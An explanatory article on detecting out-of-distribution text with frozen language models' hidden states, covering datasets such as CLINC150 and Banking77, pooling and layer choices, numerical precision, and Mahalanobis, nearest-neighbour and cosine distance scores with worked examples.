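# Detecting unfamiliar text with the hidden states of frozen large language models

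## What it means to flag unfamiliar text with a frozen model

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a new text comes from the same source, or belongs to the same set of classes, as a given collection of texts. For example, a bank might build a chat assistant to handle a fixed list of requests, such as showing a balance, moving money between accounts, or reporting a lost card. A customer then types "do I need a visa to visit Japan?" None of the listed requests fits, but a classifier trained on the list must still pick one. Since Visa is also a card network, it may well pick something about cards and trigger an answer about card fees. A fallback reply would serve the customer better, but for that the system needs some signal that the question doesn't belong.

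Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, considered the same situation using a personal-finance assistant. They argued that users will inevitably ask questions outside a system's range, since most don't know where the range ends. They also argued that accepting one of these stray questions is worse than turning away a legitimate one, because the first mistake gives the user a completely wrong answer and the second only makes the user try again. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, sorted in-range questions into 150 intents (the actions a user might want) with about 96% accuracy. But the best system in the comparison caught only 66% of the stray questions, even after training on 250 examples of them.

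A system can also detect unfamiliar text by measuring distance. A pretrained language model converts every text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts of a similar kind tend to get similar vectors. If the vector of a new question is far from the vectors of the bank's past questions, the system can flag the question without training the model further. The flag concerns only the input. *AP-OOD* (2026) distinguishes this task from hallucination detection, which looks for prompts that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully.

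### Reference sets, far-OOD and near-OOD

The reference set, or in-distribution (ID) data, is the collection of text that counts as familiar. Text that does not come from the reference set's source or classes is out-of-distribution (OOD). The user chooses the reference set, and *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) notes in a footnote that it is unrelated to the data on which the model was originally trained. A model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly processed thousands of questions about travel visas, but those questions are still OOD for the bank. If the bank opened a travel desk and added visa questions to its reference set, they would become ID without any change to the model.

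OOD text can be far-OOD or near-OOD, and near-OOD text is harder to detect. Far-OOD text comes from a different domain or dataset than the reference set, while near-OOD text comes from the same domain but has a topic or intent that the reference set lacks. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) give an example of each in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* If the reference set holds sentences that express an opinion, such as "Nelson's intentions are good", then "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD. If the reference set holds only requests for bank transfers, such as "I would like to make a transfer", then "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD.

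Near and far describe how two collections relate, so the same text can be near-OOD for one reference set and far-OOD for another. Some cases fall in between, such as the visa question, which comes from a different domain than banking but has the same length and tone as the other messages the assistant receives.

Researchers disagree about whether a text is OOD when its style or domain differs from the reference collection but its labels are the same. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) counts a text as OOD only if its true label falls outside the reference classes. By that definition, a long film review from IMDB is not OOD for a collection of short film-review sentences, because both carry the labels "positive" and "negative" and a classifier could still sort it correctly. Uppaal and colleagues include this pair in their tests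 and call this kind of change background shift. The distance between vectors may be large whether or not the labels change, so whether a flag is a success or a false alarm depends on the definition the experimenter picked.

### Encoders, decoder-only models and the word "zero-shot"

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. In Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba with about four billion weights, a hidden state just below the top layer has 2,560 numbers.

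BERT and its successor RoBERTa are encoders. They read the whole text in both directions, so a word's hidden state reflects the text on both sides of it, and they are pretrained to fill in masked words. LLaMA and Qwen are decoder-only models. They read from left to right and learn to predict the next token, so a token's hidden state can reflect only the text up to that point. Nearly all the early work on detecting unfamiliar text used encoders. Liu and colleagues questioned whether it would carry over to decoder-only models, because next-token training specialises their hidden states for prediction, and a state that predicts the next word well need not summarise the sentence well. One also has to choose a pooling rule, which turns many token vectors into one text vector, for instance by taking the last token or the mean.

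A model is frozen when nobody updates its weights on familiar or unfamiliar data. Uppaal and colleagues call detection with such a model zero-shot, and Liu and colleagues call it "zero-grad", after the gradient updates that it leaves out. The first term can mislead, because in most writing on language models "zero-shot" means that the user supplies no examples of the task. Here the user supplies plenty. The procedure runs as follows:

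1. Run the reference texts through the frozen model and keep one vector for each text.
2. Summarise these vectors, for example by their mean and their spread in each direction, or simply store them all.
3. Run the new text through the same model and compute how far its vector lies from the summary or from the nearest stored vectors.
4. Flag the text if the distance exceeds a threshold, which the user usually sets so that 95% of familiar texts pass.

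Only the third step works without reference texts, and even there the distance must be measured from something. No step requires unfamiliar texts, which is convenient because nobody can list in advance everything that customers might ask.

A class-conditional detector computes one mean for each class in the reference set, so each past question needs a label, such as "transfers" or "lost cards". A label-free detector fits a single distribution to all the reference texts together. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, argue for the label-free version because class labels often don't exist where people can type anything. A detector can use a frozen language model and still have a trained part of its own. One of the two detectors that Barkley and colleagues test includes a network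 of about 8 million parameters that learns to remove noise from the language model's vectors. The network trains in two minutes on a single graphics card, and the language model's weights don't change.

One appeal of this approach is that it needs little extra computation, because an assistant built on a language model already computes hidden states for every incoming question and the detector can reuse them. Barkley and colleagues measured about 5.4 milliseconds of extra delay for their small network on Qwen3-4B, and the check can run before the model starts to write a reply.

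### The older procedure: fine-tune an encoder, then score distances

Until about 2023, the standard method began by training the model. Zhou and colleagues, for example, start from RoBERTa and train it for ten epochs (passes through the data) to classify texts from a labelled reference set. They add a contrastive loss to the usual classification loss. The contrastive loss pulls the vectors of texts in the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. In their preferred version, it pushes apart only different-class pairs that are closer than the largest distance between any two same-class texts in the current batch. After training, they take the vectors of held-out reference texts from the layer just before the classifier's output, and compute a mean for each class and one shared measure of spread. A new text's score is its distance to the nearest class mean.

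The training stage looked necessary for several reasons. The simplest is that the system needed a classifier anyway. A bank assistant, for example, has to tell requests about transfers from reports of lost cards. The way to get such a classifier was to fine-tune an encoder, and the detector was then added to it. Zhou and colleagues therefore required that the detector not hurt accuracy on the main task.

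The alternatives to distance also had known defects. The detector could flag any text for which no class received a high probability, but classifiers often give high probabilities to texts that belong to none of their classes. Developers could instead train on examples of unfamiliar text, but such examples are expensive and never complete. When Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to write out-of-scope questions, only about 69% of the results were out of scope. Zhou and colleagues tried to do without such examples by treating the reference classes as unfamiliar to one another. They reasoned that if training forces each class into a tight cluster with empty space around it, texts from unknown classes should land in the empty space.

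The main hypothesis was that fine-tuning would adapt a model's vectors to the reference set, and that the adapted vectors would separate familiar from unfamiliar text better than general-purpose ones. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) follows this pattern, computing distances with a RoBERTa model first trained to classify the reference intents. Even *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021), which needs no class labels, uses two other kinds of fine-tuning to improve its detector.

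Uppaal and colleagues asked whether the training stage was needed, and say they were the first to apply distance-based detection directly to a pretrained language model. That claim seems slightly too strong, since Barkley and colleagues list the basic detector from *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* among the frozen approaches. However, Uppaal and colleagues do appear to be the first to make a systematic comparison. The frozen model did better on text from other domains and worse on new topics within one domain. The comparison used RoBERTa, an encoder, so it does not show how a decoder-only model would perform.

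### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers recur in nearly every experiment, and one of them is FPR95. Suppose a tester has 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar texts, and the detector gives each a score that should be higher for unfamiliar ones. The tester sets the threshold so that 95 of the familiar texts score below it and pass. If 20 of the unfamiliar texts also pass, the FPR95 is 20/100, or 0.20. Lower is better. FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar text that passes, though most people would expect the term to mean a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report the same quantity as FAR95 or FAR@95.

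AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. With 100 texts of each kind there are 10,000 such pairs, and if the unfamiliar text scores higher in 9,300 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

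A detector's FPR95 only loosely constrains its AUROC. In the example above, the 80 unfamiliar texts that failed to pass all score higher than the 95 familiar texts that passed, so the detector ranks those 7,600 pairs correctly. The 20 unfamiliar texts that passed all score lower than the 5 familiar texts that failed, so it ranks those 100 pairs wrongly. The remaining 2,300 pairs could go either way. An FPR95 of 0.20 is therefore compatible with an AUROC anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99, and a detector with a good AUROC can still let through many unfamiliar texts at the threshold someone would actually use.

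Neither number depends on how common unfamiliar texts are, but the share of flags that are false alarms does. If the same detector processes 1,000 questions, 50 of them unfamiliar, it flags 40 of the unfamiliar ones and about 48 of the 950 familiar ones. More than half of its flags are then false alarms.

### The datasets that recur

- 20 Newsgroups is a topic-classification dataset of newsgroup posts in 20 classes. It often serves as the reference set in far-OOD tests.
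- SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews with the labels positive and negative.
- CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues built, has 22,500 short queries to an assistant, covering 150 intents in 10 domains such as banking, travel and cooking, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries that match none of the intents ("how are my sports teams doing").
- Banking77, from *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), has 13,083 customer-service queries in 77 intents, all from banking. Some of the intents partly overlap.
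- NewsCategory consists of news items from HuffPost, sorted by section. Uppaal and colleagues divide its classes into a familiar and an unfamiliar half for near-OOD tests, and keep look-alike classes such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side.

CLINC150 needs a warning, because a result "on CLINC150" can refer to quite different tests. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020), for instance, runs some of its experiments on one domain at a time. Four of the set-ups in use are these:

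| Work | Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Larson and colleagues | all 150 intents | the out-of-scope queries |
| *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference*, single-domain tests | the 15 intents of one domain | the same out-of-scope queries |
| Liu and colleagues | half the intents of the banking or the travel domain | the other half of the same domain |
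| Uppaal and colleagues | 20 Newsgroups | the out-of-scope queries |

Uppaal and colleagues run a far-OOD test, in which the detector has to tell newsgroup posts from one-line requests to an assistant. Liu and colleagues run a near-OOD test, in which it has to separate, say, a question about a bank balance from a question about a bill. Some papers drop the out-of-scope queries altogether. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which keeps them, names two earlier text-clustering studies that dropped them, one of which also used a different version of the dataset. AUROCs from different rows of the table are hard to compare, even for the same model and the same distance.

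## Turning a text into one vector inside a decoder-only model

A distance-based detector needs one vector for each text, but a language model computes hundreds. The question "what is in my bank account?" is about seven tokens long, so Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, computes about 250 hidden states for it. A detector's designer has to choose a layer and a rule for combining the tokens' hidden states at that layer. The distance is computed afterward, so it cannot recover information that these choices discard.

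### From tokens to hidden states

The model first replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table, so "bank" starts with the same vector in every text. Each layer then changes the vectors in two steps. The first step, attention, adds a weighted mix of information from other tokens to each token's vector. In the second, a small network processes each vector separately and adds its output to that vector. After a few layers the vector for "bank" depends on its context, so it differs between "my savings bank" and "the muddy river bank".

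In a decoder-only model, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Without this restriction, the model would have access during training to the token it has to predict. As a result, in the question above, only the state at the closing question mark can depend on the whole text.

An encoder has no such restriction, so BERT can put a special classification token in front of every text and let its hidden state draw on every word that follows. Part of BERT's pretraining uses that state to predict whether two passages belong together, which pushes it towards describing the whole input. Earlier detectors built on encoders could therefore use this state as the sentence vector.

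A classification token does not work in a decoder-only model. At the front, it could not draw on the text that follows, so its hidden state would be identical for every text. At the end, it could draw on the whole text, but next-token training never taught the frozen model to summarize the text there. The natural substitute is the text's own last token. Among the text's tokens, only the last has a hidden state that can reflect the whole text, and the model has to predict the continuation from that state, which requires some representation of what came before. Liu and colleagues use the last token's vector where encoder studies used the classification token.

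### Last token or mean

The main alternative is mean pooling, which Barkley and colleagues use for all their language models. If h₁ to h_L are the hidden states of a text at one layer, the text's vector is

z = (m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … + m_L h_L) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L)

where mᵢ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length. Last-token pooling also needs care with padding. If the filler comes after the text, the final position in the batch holds a filler token, and a careless implementation compares texts by their padding. Barkley and colleagues average BERT's tokens too, although BERT has a classification token, so the pooling rule stays the same when they compare it with Qwen3.

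Last-token pooling uses only the hidden state of the final token. In a short text that state can reflect every word, but it also depends heavily on which token comes last. "Do I need a visa to visit Japan" ends in "Japan", unless the writer adds a question mark. If most of the bank's past questions end in a question mark and a batch of new ones doesn't, part of the measured distance comes from punctuation. In a long text the ending may have little to do with the subject. A newsgroup post can close with a signature, and cutting long posts at a maximum length may leave the last token in the middle of a sentence.

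A template can make the vector depend less on the text's final word. For fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues wrap each text in a short template that ends with a marker for the expected output. If the detector takes its vector from the end of that template, the token there is the same and plays the same role for every text, so differences between vectors should come from the text before it.

Mean pooling has nearly opposite weaknesses. In a decoder, the early tokens' states reflect only the opening of the text, and every text that starts with "what" has the same first hidden state. In a five-token query, that state is a fifth of the average. Averages over few tokens are also noisy. If token states varied independently around a text's centre, the average of 9 tokens would scatter a third as much as a single token, and the average of 400 a twentieth as much. Real token states aren't independent,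 so the gain is smaller, but short texts should still scatter more than long ones. In a reference set of mixed lengths, short familiar texts would then be more likely to trigger false alarms.

Barkley and colleagues found a related instability when they scored prompts before reaching the end. Scores based on only a few tokens were unreliable, but they stabilized as the average covered more of the query. The detector was trained on averages over complete queries, so part of the instability may come from that mismatch rather than from noise.

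On long texts the average is stable but can dilute what matters. If a customer writes 190 tokens about a disputed payment and then asks for a visa in 10 tokens, the visa request makes up 5% of the average. The last token would probably reflect the request better because it comes directly after it, but this advantage could vanish if the request came first.

These effects follow from how the two rules work, but measurements that isolate them are harder to find. Comparing the results of Liu and colleagues with those of Barkley and colleagues can't isolate the effect of pooling, because the two groups also use different models, detectors and test sets. There are two comparisons on the same model, both limited.

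Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, studied Google's Gemma-2 models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in which each nonzero entry ideally stands for a recognisable feature such as "terms related to acquisitions". They report in a footnote, without figures, that features averaged over all tokens gave a more stable signal than the features of the final token. This finding may not carry over to distances between ordinary hidden states, because it concerns sparse features.

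The other comparison comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, a method for rejecting requests outside a service's range. They had Qwen2.5-14B write 500 paraphrases of banking questions from Banking77, keeping the original intent. Their default detector, a small classifier trained on last-token states, barely separated the paraphrases from the originals (AUROC 0.60). Versions using mean-pooled states clearly separated them.

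The last token's vector, like the average, carries the change in wording, although the trained classifier made little use of it. Mahalanobis distance at the same layer, apparently on the same last-token states, reached an AUROC of 1.00. A distance detector with either pooling rule may therefore flag a familiar request because it is phrased differently, which would be a false alarm for a bank assistant. The experiment used machine-written paraphrases, which probably share a recognisable style, so human rephrasing might produce a smaller shift.

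Li and colleagues tried alternative readouts on new banking intents, where the meaning does change, and gained only a moderate improvement. These results suggest that the pooling rule affects how strongly a detector responds to wording, but they give little reason to expect it to solve the harder problem of telling similar intents apart.

### Which layer

Most detectors use a layer near the top, a habit inherited from classifiers, where the natural choice was the vector just below the output. Barkley and colleagues take the penultimate layer of Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues plot vectors from the "penultimate layer", which they describe as "before the top head layer", and measure anisotropy at the last layer. "Penultimate" is ambiguous because it means the top transformer layer if the output head counts as a layer, and the one below it otherwise. Anyone reproducing a result should check the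 code.

Information about a text's general subject could be easiest to extract from a decoder's middle layers, because the early layers mostly represent individual words and the final layers prepare the prediction of the next token.

Shaheen and Mendelson measured something close to this in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. They used AGNews, a collection of news items in four categories (world affairs, sports, business and technology). For each text and layer, they averaged the sparse features over tokens, dropped features that are active in nearly all text, and kept the ten strongest. They then compared pairs of texts from the same category by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. For example, two texts that share five of their ten features have 15 distinct features in total, so their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

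Agreement was lower in the early layers, rose in the middle layers, and fell in the top layers, where the features became more specific to each text. The pattern held when they kept more than ten features. They call layers 0 to 4 the lexical zone, 6 to 18 the semantic trunk, and 20 to 25 the specific zone.

Shaheen and Mendelson note that high agreement among familiar texts doesn't guarantee good detection, because unfamiliar texts might share the same features. They therefore recorded which features occurred in the familiar texts at each layer, and scored a new text by the share of its features that appeared in that record. The mean AUROC across 12 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections was 0.84. It rose to 0.92 when they recorded which features at one layer occurred together with which features at the next. Extending this to three layers brought no further gain (0.91).

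This suggests that a detector limited to one layer loses useful information, though this may be true only for sparse features. When Shaheen and Mendelson replaced those features with the positions of the 32 strongest raw activations at each layer, the mean AUROC of one of their sequence models on AGNews fell from 0.91 to 0.75. This replacement discards most of each hidden state, so the drop is weak evidence about distances computed on the full vector.

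Detectors that use more layers do not always do better with frozen BERT either. Barkley and colleagues compared their label-free Mahalanobis distance on a single mean-pooled vector with an older detector that combines distances from all 12 layers. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.791 on CLINC150, against 0.767 for the older detector, and 0.965 against 0.933 with SST-2 as the reference set. The two methods differ in more than the number of layers, so the gap may not come from the layers alone.

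To choose a layer, Li and colleagues train a logistic readout at every layer to separate reference texts from a sample of unfamiliar ones. The readout converts a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers into a score between 0 and 1. They train on 70% of the unfamiliar sample, compute the AUROC on the other 30%, and keep the layer where it is highest. They repeat this for each of seven models, including LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, and for each boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text. They describe the selected layers as intermediate when the reference set was SST-2 and the unfamiliar texts came from a German–English translation corpus.

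The best layer depends on the model and the kind of unfamiliar text. Within one family of models, though, its relative depth (its position divided by the number of layers) seems fairly constant. Li and colleagues repeated the search on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, using three pairs of collections: SST-2 against general questions, one half of Banking77's intents against the other, and 20 Newsgroups against sentence pairs from an inference dataset. For each pair, the selected layer stayed at roughly the same relative depth across the three model sizes. A developer could perhaps run the search on a small model and reuse the relative depth on a larger one from the same family.

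SCOPE leaves the language model frozen, but it needs sample unfamiliar texts to pick the layer and train the readout, and a strictly zero-shot detector has no such samples. On some boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar text, the samples are close to the final test texts. In the Banking77 split, both come from the same excluded half of the intents. A bank using SCOPE would have to collect such examples, which plain distance detection does not need.

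A poor sample can also mislead. When Li and colleagues used general questions as the sample and tested on the inference dataset, the readout's AUROC averaged 0.75 and varied widely between runs. Their trained readout mostly beats final-layer detectors, but this doesn't settle the layer question either, because the readout differs from those detectors in both its training and its layer.

Without unfamiliar samples, a developer can fix the layer in advance or look for the depth where the reference texts agree most, as in the Gemma-2 profile. It remains to be tested whether the layer with the highest agreement also best separates familiar from unfamiliar text. I would treat the penultimate layer only as a convention with decent results behind it.

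### Numerical precision

Running a model at lower precision also changes its hidden states. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, 14 at 16 bits and 7 at 8 bits, so many people use lower precision to save memory. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the conversion rounds the weights coarsely, and the small errors pass through every layer into the final vector.

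Liu and colleagues measured the effect on frozen LLaMA-7B with SST-2 as the reference set:

| Precision | Mahalanobis AUROC | Cosine AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| 16-bit | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| 8-bit | 0.955 | 0.960 |

Halving the precision to 16 bits barely affects detection. At 8 bits the AUROC is still high, but the share of familiar–unfamiliar pairs that the Mahalanobis detector ranks wrongly grows from 0.9% to 4.5%. Detection with cosine distance worsens slightly less.

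This result comes from one 2023 model on a far-OOD test, where the margin between familiar and unfamiliar text is wide. Conversion to 8-bit might reduce accuracy more on near-OOD tests, where the margin is narrower, though newer conversion methods might reduce it less. The reference vectors and the new text's vector should come from the same model at the same precision. Otherwise rounding shifts every new text away from the reference set, and the detector may count that shift as unfamiliarity.

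## Distance scores and the dispute over cosine distance

The detector computes a score from each new text's vector, with higher scores for less familiar texts. The simplest score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the average reference vector. It works poorly when the reference vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, because the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another.

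Euclidean distance can rank texts differently from distance measured in standard deviations. Suppose four reference texts have the vectors (8, 0.5), (8, −0.5), (12, 0.5) and (12, −0.5). Their mean is (10, 0). The variance, which is the average squared deviation from the mean, is 4 for the first number and 0.25 for the second, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Text A has the vector (13, 0) and text B has (10, 1.5). A's Euclidean distance from the mean is 3 and B's is 1.5, so A seems less familiar. But A is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and B is 3, so B seems less familiar by that measure.

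### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures a text's distance from the mean in standard deviations. When the coordinates vary independently, as they do here, one squares the deviation in each coordinate, divides by that coordinate's variance and adds the results to get the squared distance. This is 3²/4 = 2.25 for A and 1.5²/0.25 = 9 for B, so B is now the less familiar text.

The coordinates of real hidden states do vary together, so the general formula needs more than a list of variances. Barkley and colleagues write the label-free version as

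S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the new text's vector, μ is the mean of all reference vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. If two coordinates usually rise together, a text in which one rises and the other falls gets a larger distance than the two deviations would suggest separately. The formula gives the squared distance. Detectors usually leave it squared, since taking the root wouldn't change the ranking of texts.

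The class-conditional version is

S(z) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the mean of class c, and the detector estimates the shared Σ from each text's deviation from its own class mean.

Both versions assume that the reference vectors are roughly Gaussian, meaning they form an ellipsoidal cloud that thins out from its centre. The label-free version assumes a single cloud, while the class-conditional version assumes one per class, all with the same shape and orientation.

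The choice between label-free and class-conditional scores matters when a new text falls between two classes. Suppose the bank's questions about transfers cluster around (8, 0) and its reports of lost cards around (12, 0), with a variance of 0.25 in both directions within each cluster. A text at (10, 0) is at the overall mean, so its label-free score is 0 and it passes as familiar. Its class-conditional score is 2²/0.25 = 16, because it is four standard deviations from the mean of either class.

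A covariance matrix for Qwen3-4B's 2,560-number vectors has about 3.3 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand reference texts. When there are fewer texts than coordinates, the texts don't vary at all in some directions, so Σ has no inverse. Zhou and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which gives those directions no weight. Barkley and colleagues add a small constant λ to every variance, which gives those directions the most weight. Suppose every reference text has a 0 in a third coordinate and a new text has a 1. The pseudo-inverse adds nothing to the new text's score, but λ = 0.01 adds 100. Two detectors called "Mahalanobis" can therefore give very different scores to a text that differs from the reference set in a direction where the reference texts don't vary.

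The signs in the published formulas also need checking. Zhou and colleagues define a high score as unfamiliar but print a minus sign in front of the Mahalanobis distance. Uppaal and colleagues define a high score as familiar but omit the minus sign. Used as printed, either formula ranks the texts backwards, so an AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.05. An AUROC far below 0.5 on an easy test usually means the sign is wrong.

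### Nearest neighbours and cosine distance

A detector can also compare the new text with individual reference texts instead of summarizing them. Uppaal and colleagues rescale every vector to length one and use the distance from the new text's vector to its k-th nearest reference vector as the score. This k-nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that the reference vectors form any particular shape.

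Cosine distance compares directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhou and colleagues take the cosine between the new text and every reference text, and keep the highest:

S(z) = − (the largest value, over all reference texts i, of cos(z, zᵢ))

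Adding 1 to this score gives the cosine distance to the nearest reference text and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (2022) also describes the score as similarity to the nearest known text. Liu and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues for the definition.

The nearest-neighbour and cosine scores are nearly equivalent. For vectors of length one, ‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)), so a shorter distance always means a higher cosine. With k = 1, Uppaal and colleagues' score therefore ranks texts exactly as Zhou and colleagues' does, and results for one are also evidence about the other. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity in a filter that flags harmful prompts by comparing them with a collection of safe ones.

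With k = 1, a single stray reference text can make the detector miss unfamiliar text. If a visa question got into the bank's records, for example, the detector would accept similar visa questions as familiar. A larger k makes this less likely.

"Cosine distance" can also mean the distance to the mean of the reference vectors, which takes less computation but can give different results. Suppose half the reference texts are at (10, 3) and half at (10, −3). Their mean is (10, 0), so a new text at (10, 0) has a cosine distance of 0 to the mean and looks more familiar than any reference text, although its cosine distance to the nearest reference text is 0.042. Such gaps between groups of reference texts are more likely in a collection with many topics than in a collection with one.

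The table shows these scores for texts A and B from the first example and for a new text C at (20, 0), which is five standard deviations from the mean.

| Score | A (13, 0) | B (10, 1.5) | C (20, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the mean | 3 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.25 | 9 | 25 |
| Cosine distance to the mean | 0 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Cosine distance to the nearest reference text | 0.0009 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 |

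Both cosine scores rank B as less familiar than A, as Mahalanobis distance does. They give A and C the same score, because the two vectors point in the same direction and cosine doesn't depend on length. Whether this is a weakness depends on what length represents in a given model. If length mostly reflects something irrelevant to the topic, a score that ignores it should do better.

These scores all take little time to compute. Li and colleagues measured 9.6 milliseconds for the language model to process a text, 9.8 with a cosine score added and 10.0 with Mahalanobis distance.

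### ReSCOPED, a local alternative

Mahalanobis distance describes the whole reference set with one mean and one matrix. ReSCOPED, the second detector that Barkley and colleagues test, looks at the neighbourhood of the new vector instead. It trains the small denoising network described earlier on the reference vectors. From a slightly noisy vector, the network estimates the direction in which reference vectors become denser and how steeply the density rises. Statisticians call this estimate the score, s(z). ReSCOPED then computes

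T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how sharply the density curves around z. For reference texts, T tends to stay near a consistent value. The detector estimates the distribution of T over the reference texts and flags a new text whose T would be rare among them.

In the two-number example, a Gaussian with the same mean and variances gives T = 1 for all four reference texts, 8.5 for B and 0.13 for A (ignoring the added noise). B therefore stands out because its T is high, and A because its T is low. Mahalanobis distance can flag only texts that are too far from the mean.

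A two-sided test makes more sense for vectors of thousands of numbers than for vectors of two. If Qwen3-4B's vectors were exactly Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar text would average 2,560, with a standard deviation of about 72. Nearly all familiar texts would lie in a thin shell around the mean, and a text close to the mean would be highly unusual. Ganguly and colleagues found such a shell when they measured the Euclidean distances of 10,000 safe prompts from their mean, using vectors of 1,024 numbers.

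Barkley and colleagues chose ReSCOPED's noise level on an image task, separating photographs of house numbers from photographs of celebrities, and then used the same value for text. This probably did little harm, because the value fell within a broad range that worked well across their models.

On frozen BERT, ReSCOPED had a higher AUROC than label-free Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150 (0.815 against 0.791) but a much lower one with SST-2 as the reference set (0.802 against 0.965).

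### The claim that cosine distance suits large language models

Liu and colleagues compared cosine distance with Mahalanobis distance and two scores based on the model's output probabilities, using frozen and fine-tuned LLaMA models. They concluded that cosine distance was the best of the four. They attribute this to the vectors of large language models being isotropic (spread evenly in all directions), which they say allows cosine distance to work well. In BERT and RoBERTa, they argue, the vectors of all texts lie in a narrow cone, so the angles between them contain little information.

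Their frozen-model results support a weaker claim. They tested four sizes of LLaMA on four reference sets, for 16 comparisons. Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in ten, cosine distance in five, and the two tied in one. The gap never exceeded 0.020. Cosine distance has a clear advantage when the reference set contains only one text per class, too few to estimate a covariance, but that result comes from fine-tuned models, so it is weak evidence about how evenly a frozen model's vectors spread.

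To measure the spread, Liu and colleagues average the cosine over all pairs of different texts in a collection:

anisotropy = |sum of cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all i ≠ j| / (n² − n)

where n is the number of texts. A value near 0 means that the vectors have no preferred direction, and a value of 1 means that they all point the same way. Using vectors from each model's last layer, they found the following:

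| Collection | LLaMA-7B | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, all domains | 0.473 | 0.999 |
| CLINC150, banking only | 0.553 | 0.999 |
| CLINC150, travel only | 0.531 | 0.999 |

LLaMA's vectors are much less anisotropic than RoBERTa's, but they are far from isotropic. Their average cosine of 0.47 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees, whereas evenly spread vectors would average about 90. With many texts, the average cosine roughly equals the squared length of the mean of the vectors after each is rescaled to length one. Just under half of the squared length of a typical LLaMA vector therefore comes from a component that all the texts share.

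Some of the similarity also comes from the texts themselves, since the requests in CLINC150 resemble one another in length and tone. LLaMA's value rises when the collection narrows to banking or travel, which suggests that part of the similarity reflects shared content.

### Testing the explanation

Cosine distance can still work when anisotropy is high. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can work well even if all the cosines fall between 0.99 and 1, as long as unfamiliar texts have slightly lower cosines. The four reference texts in the worked example have an anisotropy of 0.996, close to RoBERTa's, and cosine distance still ranks B as less familiar than A.

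Some, but not all, of RoBERTa's results support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that frozen RoBERTa-large, with 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, reached a cosine AUROC of 0.998, the same as LLaMA-7B. Uppaal and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score on the smaller RoBERTa-base reached 1.000 on six of seven unfamiliar collections and 0.988 on the other.

The exception is SST-2 as the reference set, where cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.919 with RoBERTa-large and 0.990 with LLaMA-7B. At the usual threshold, it accepted 41% of unfamiliar texts with RoBERTa-large and under 1% with LLaMA-7B. Mahalanobis distance did better on the same RoBERTa vectors, with an AUROC of 0.971. These results roughly fit the cone explanation, so the anisotropy may make cosine distance less accurate on some reference sets while leaving it nearly perfect on others.

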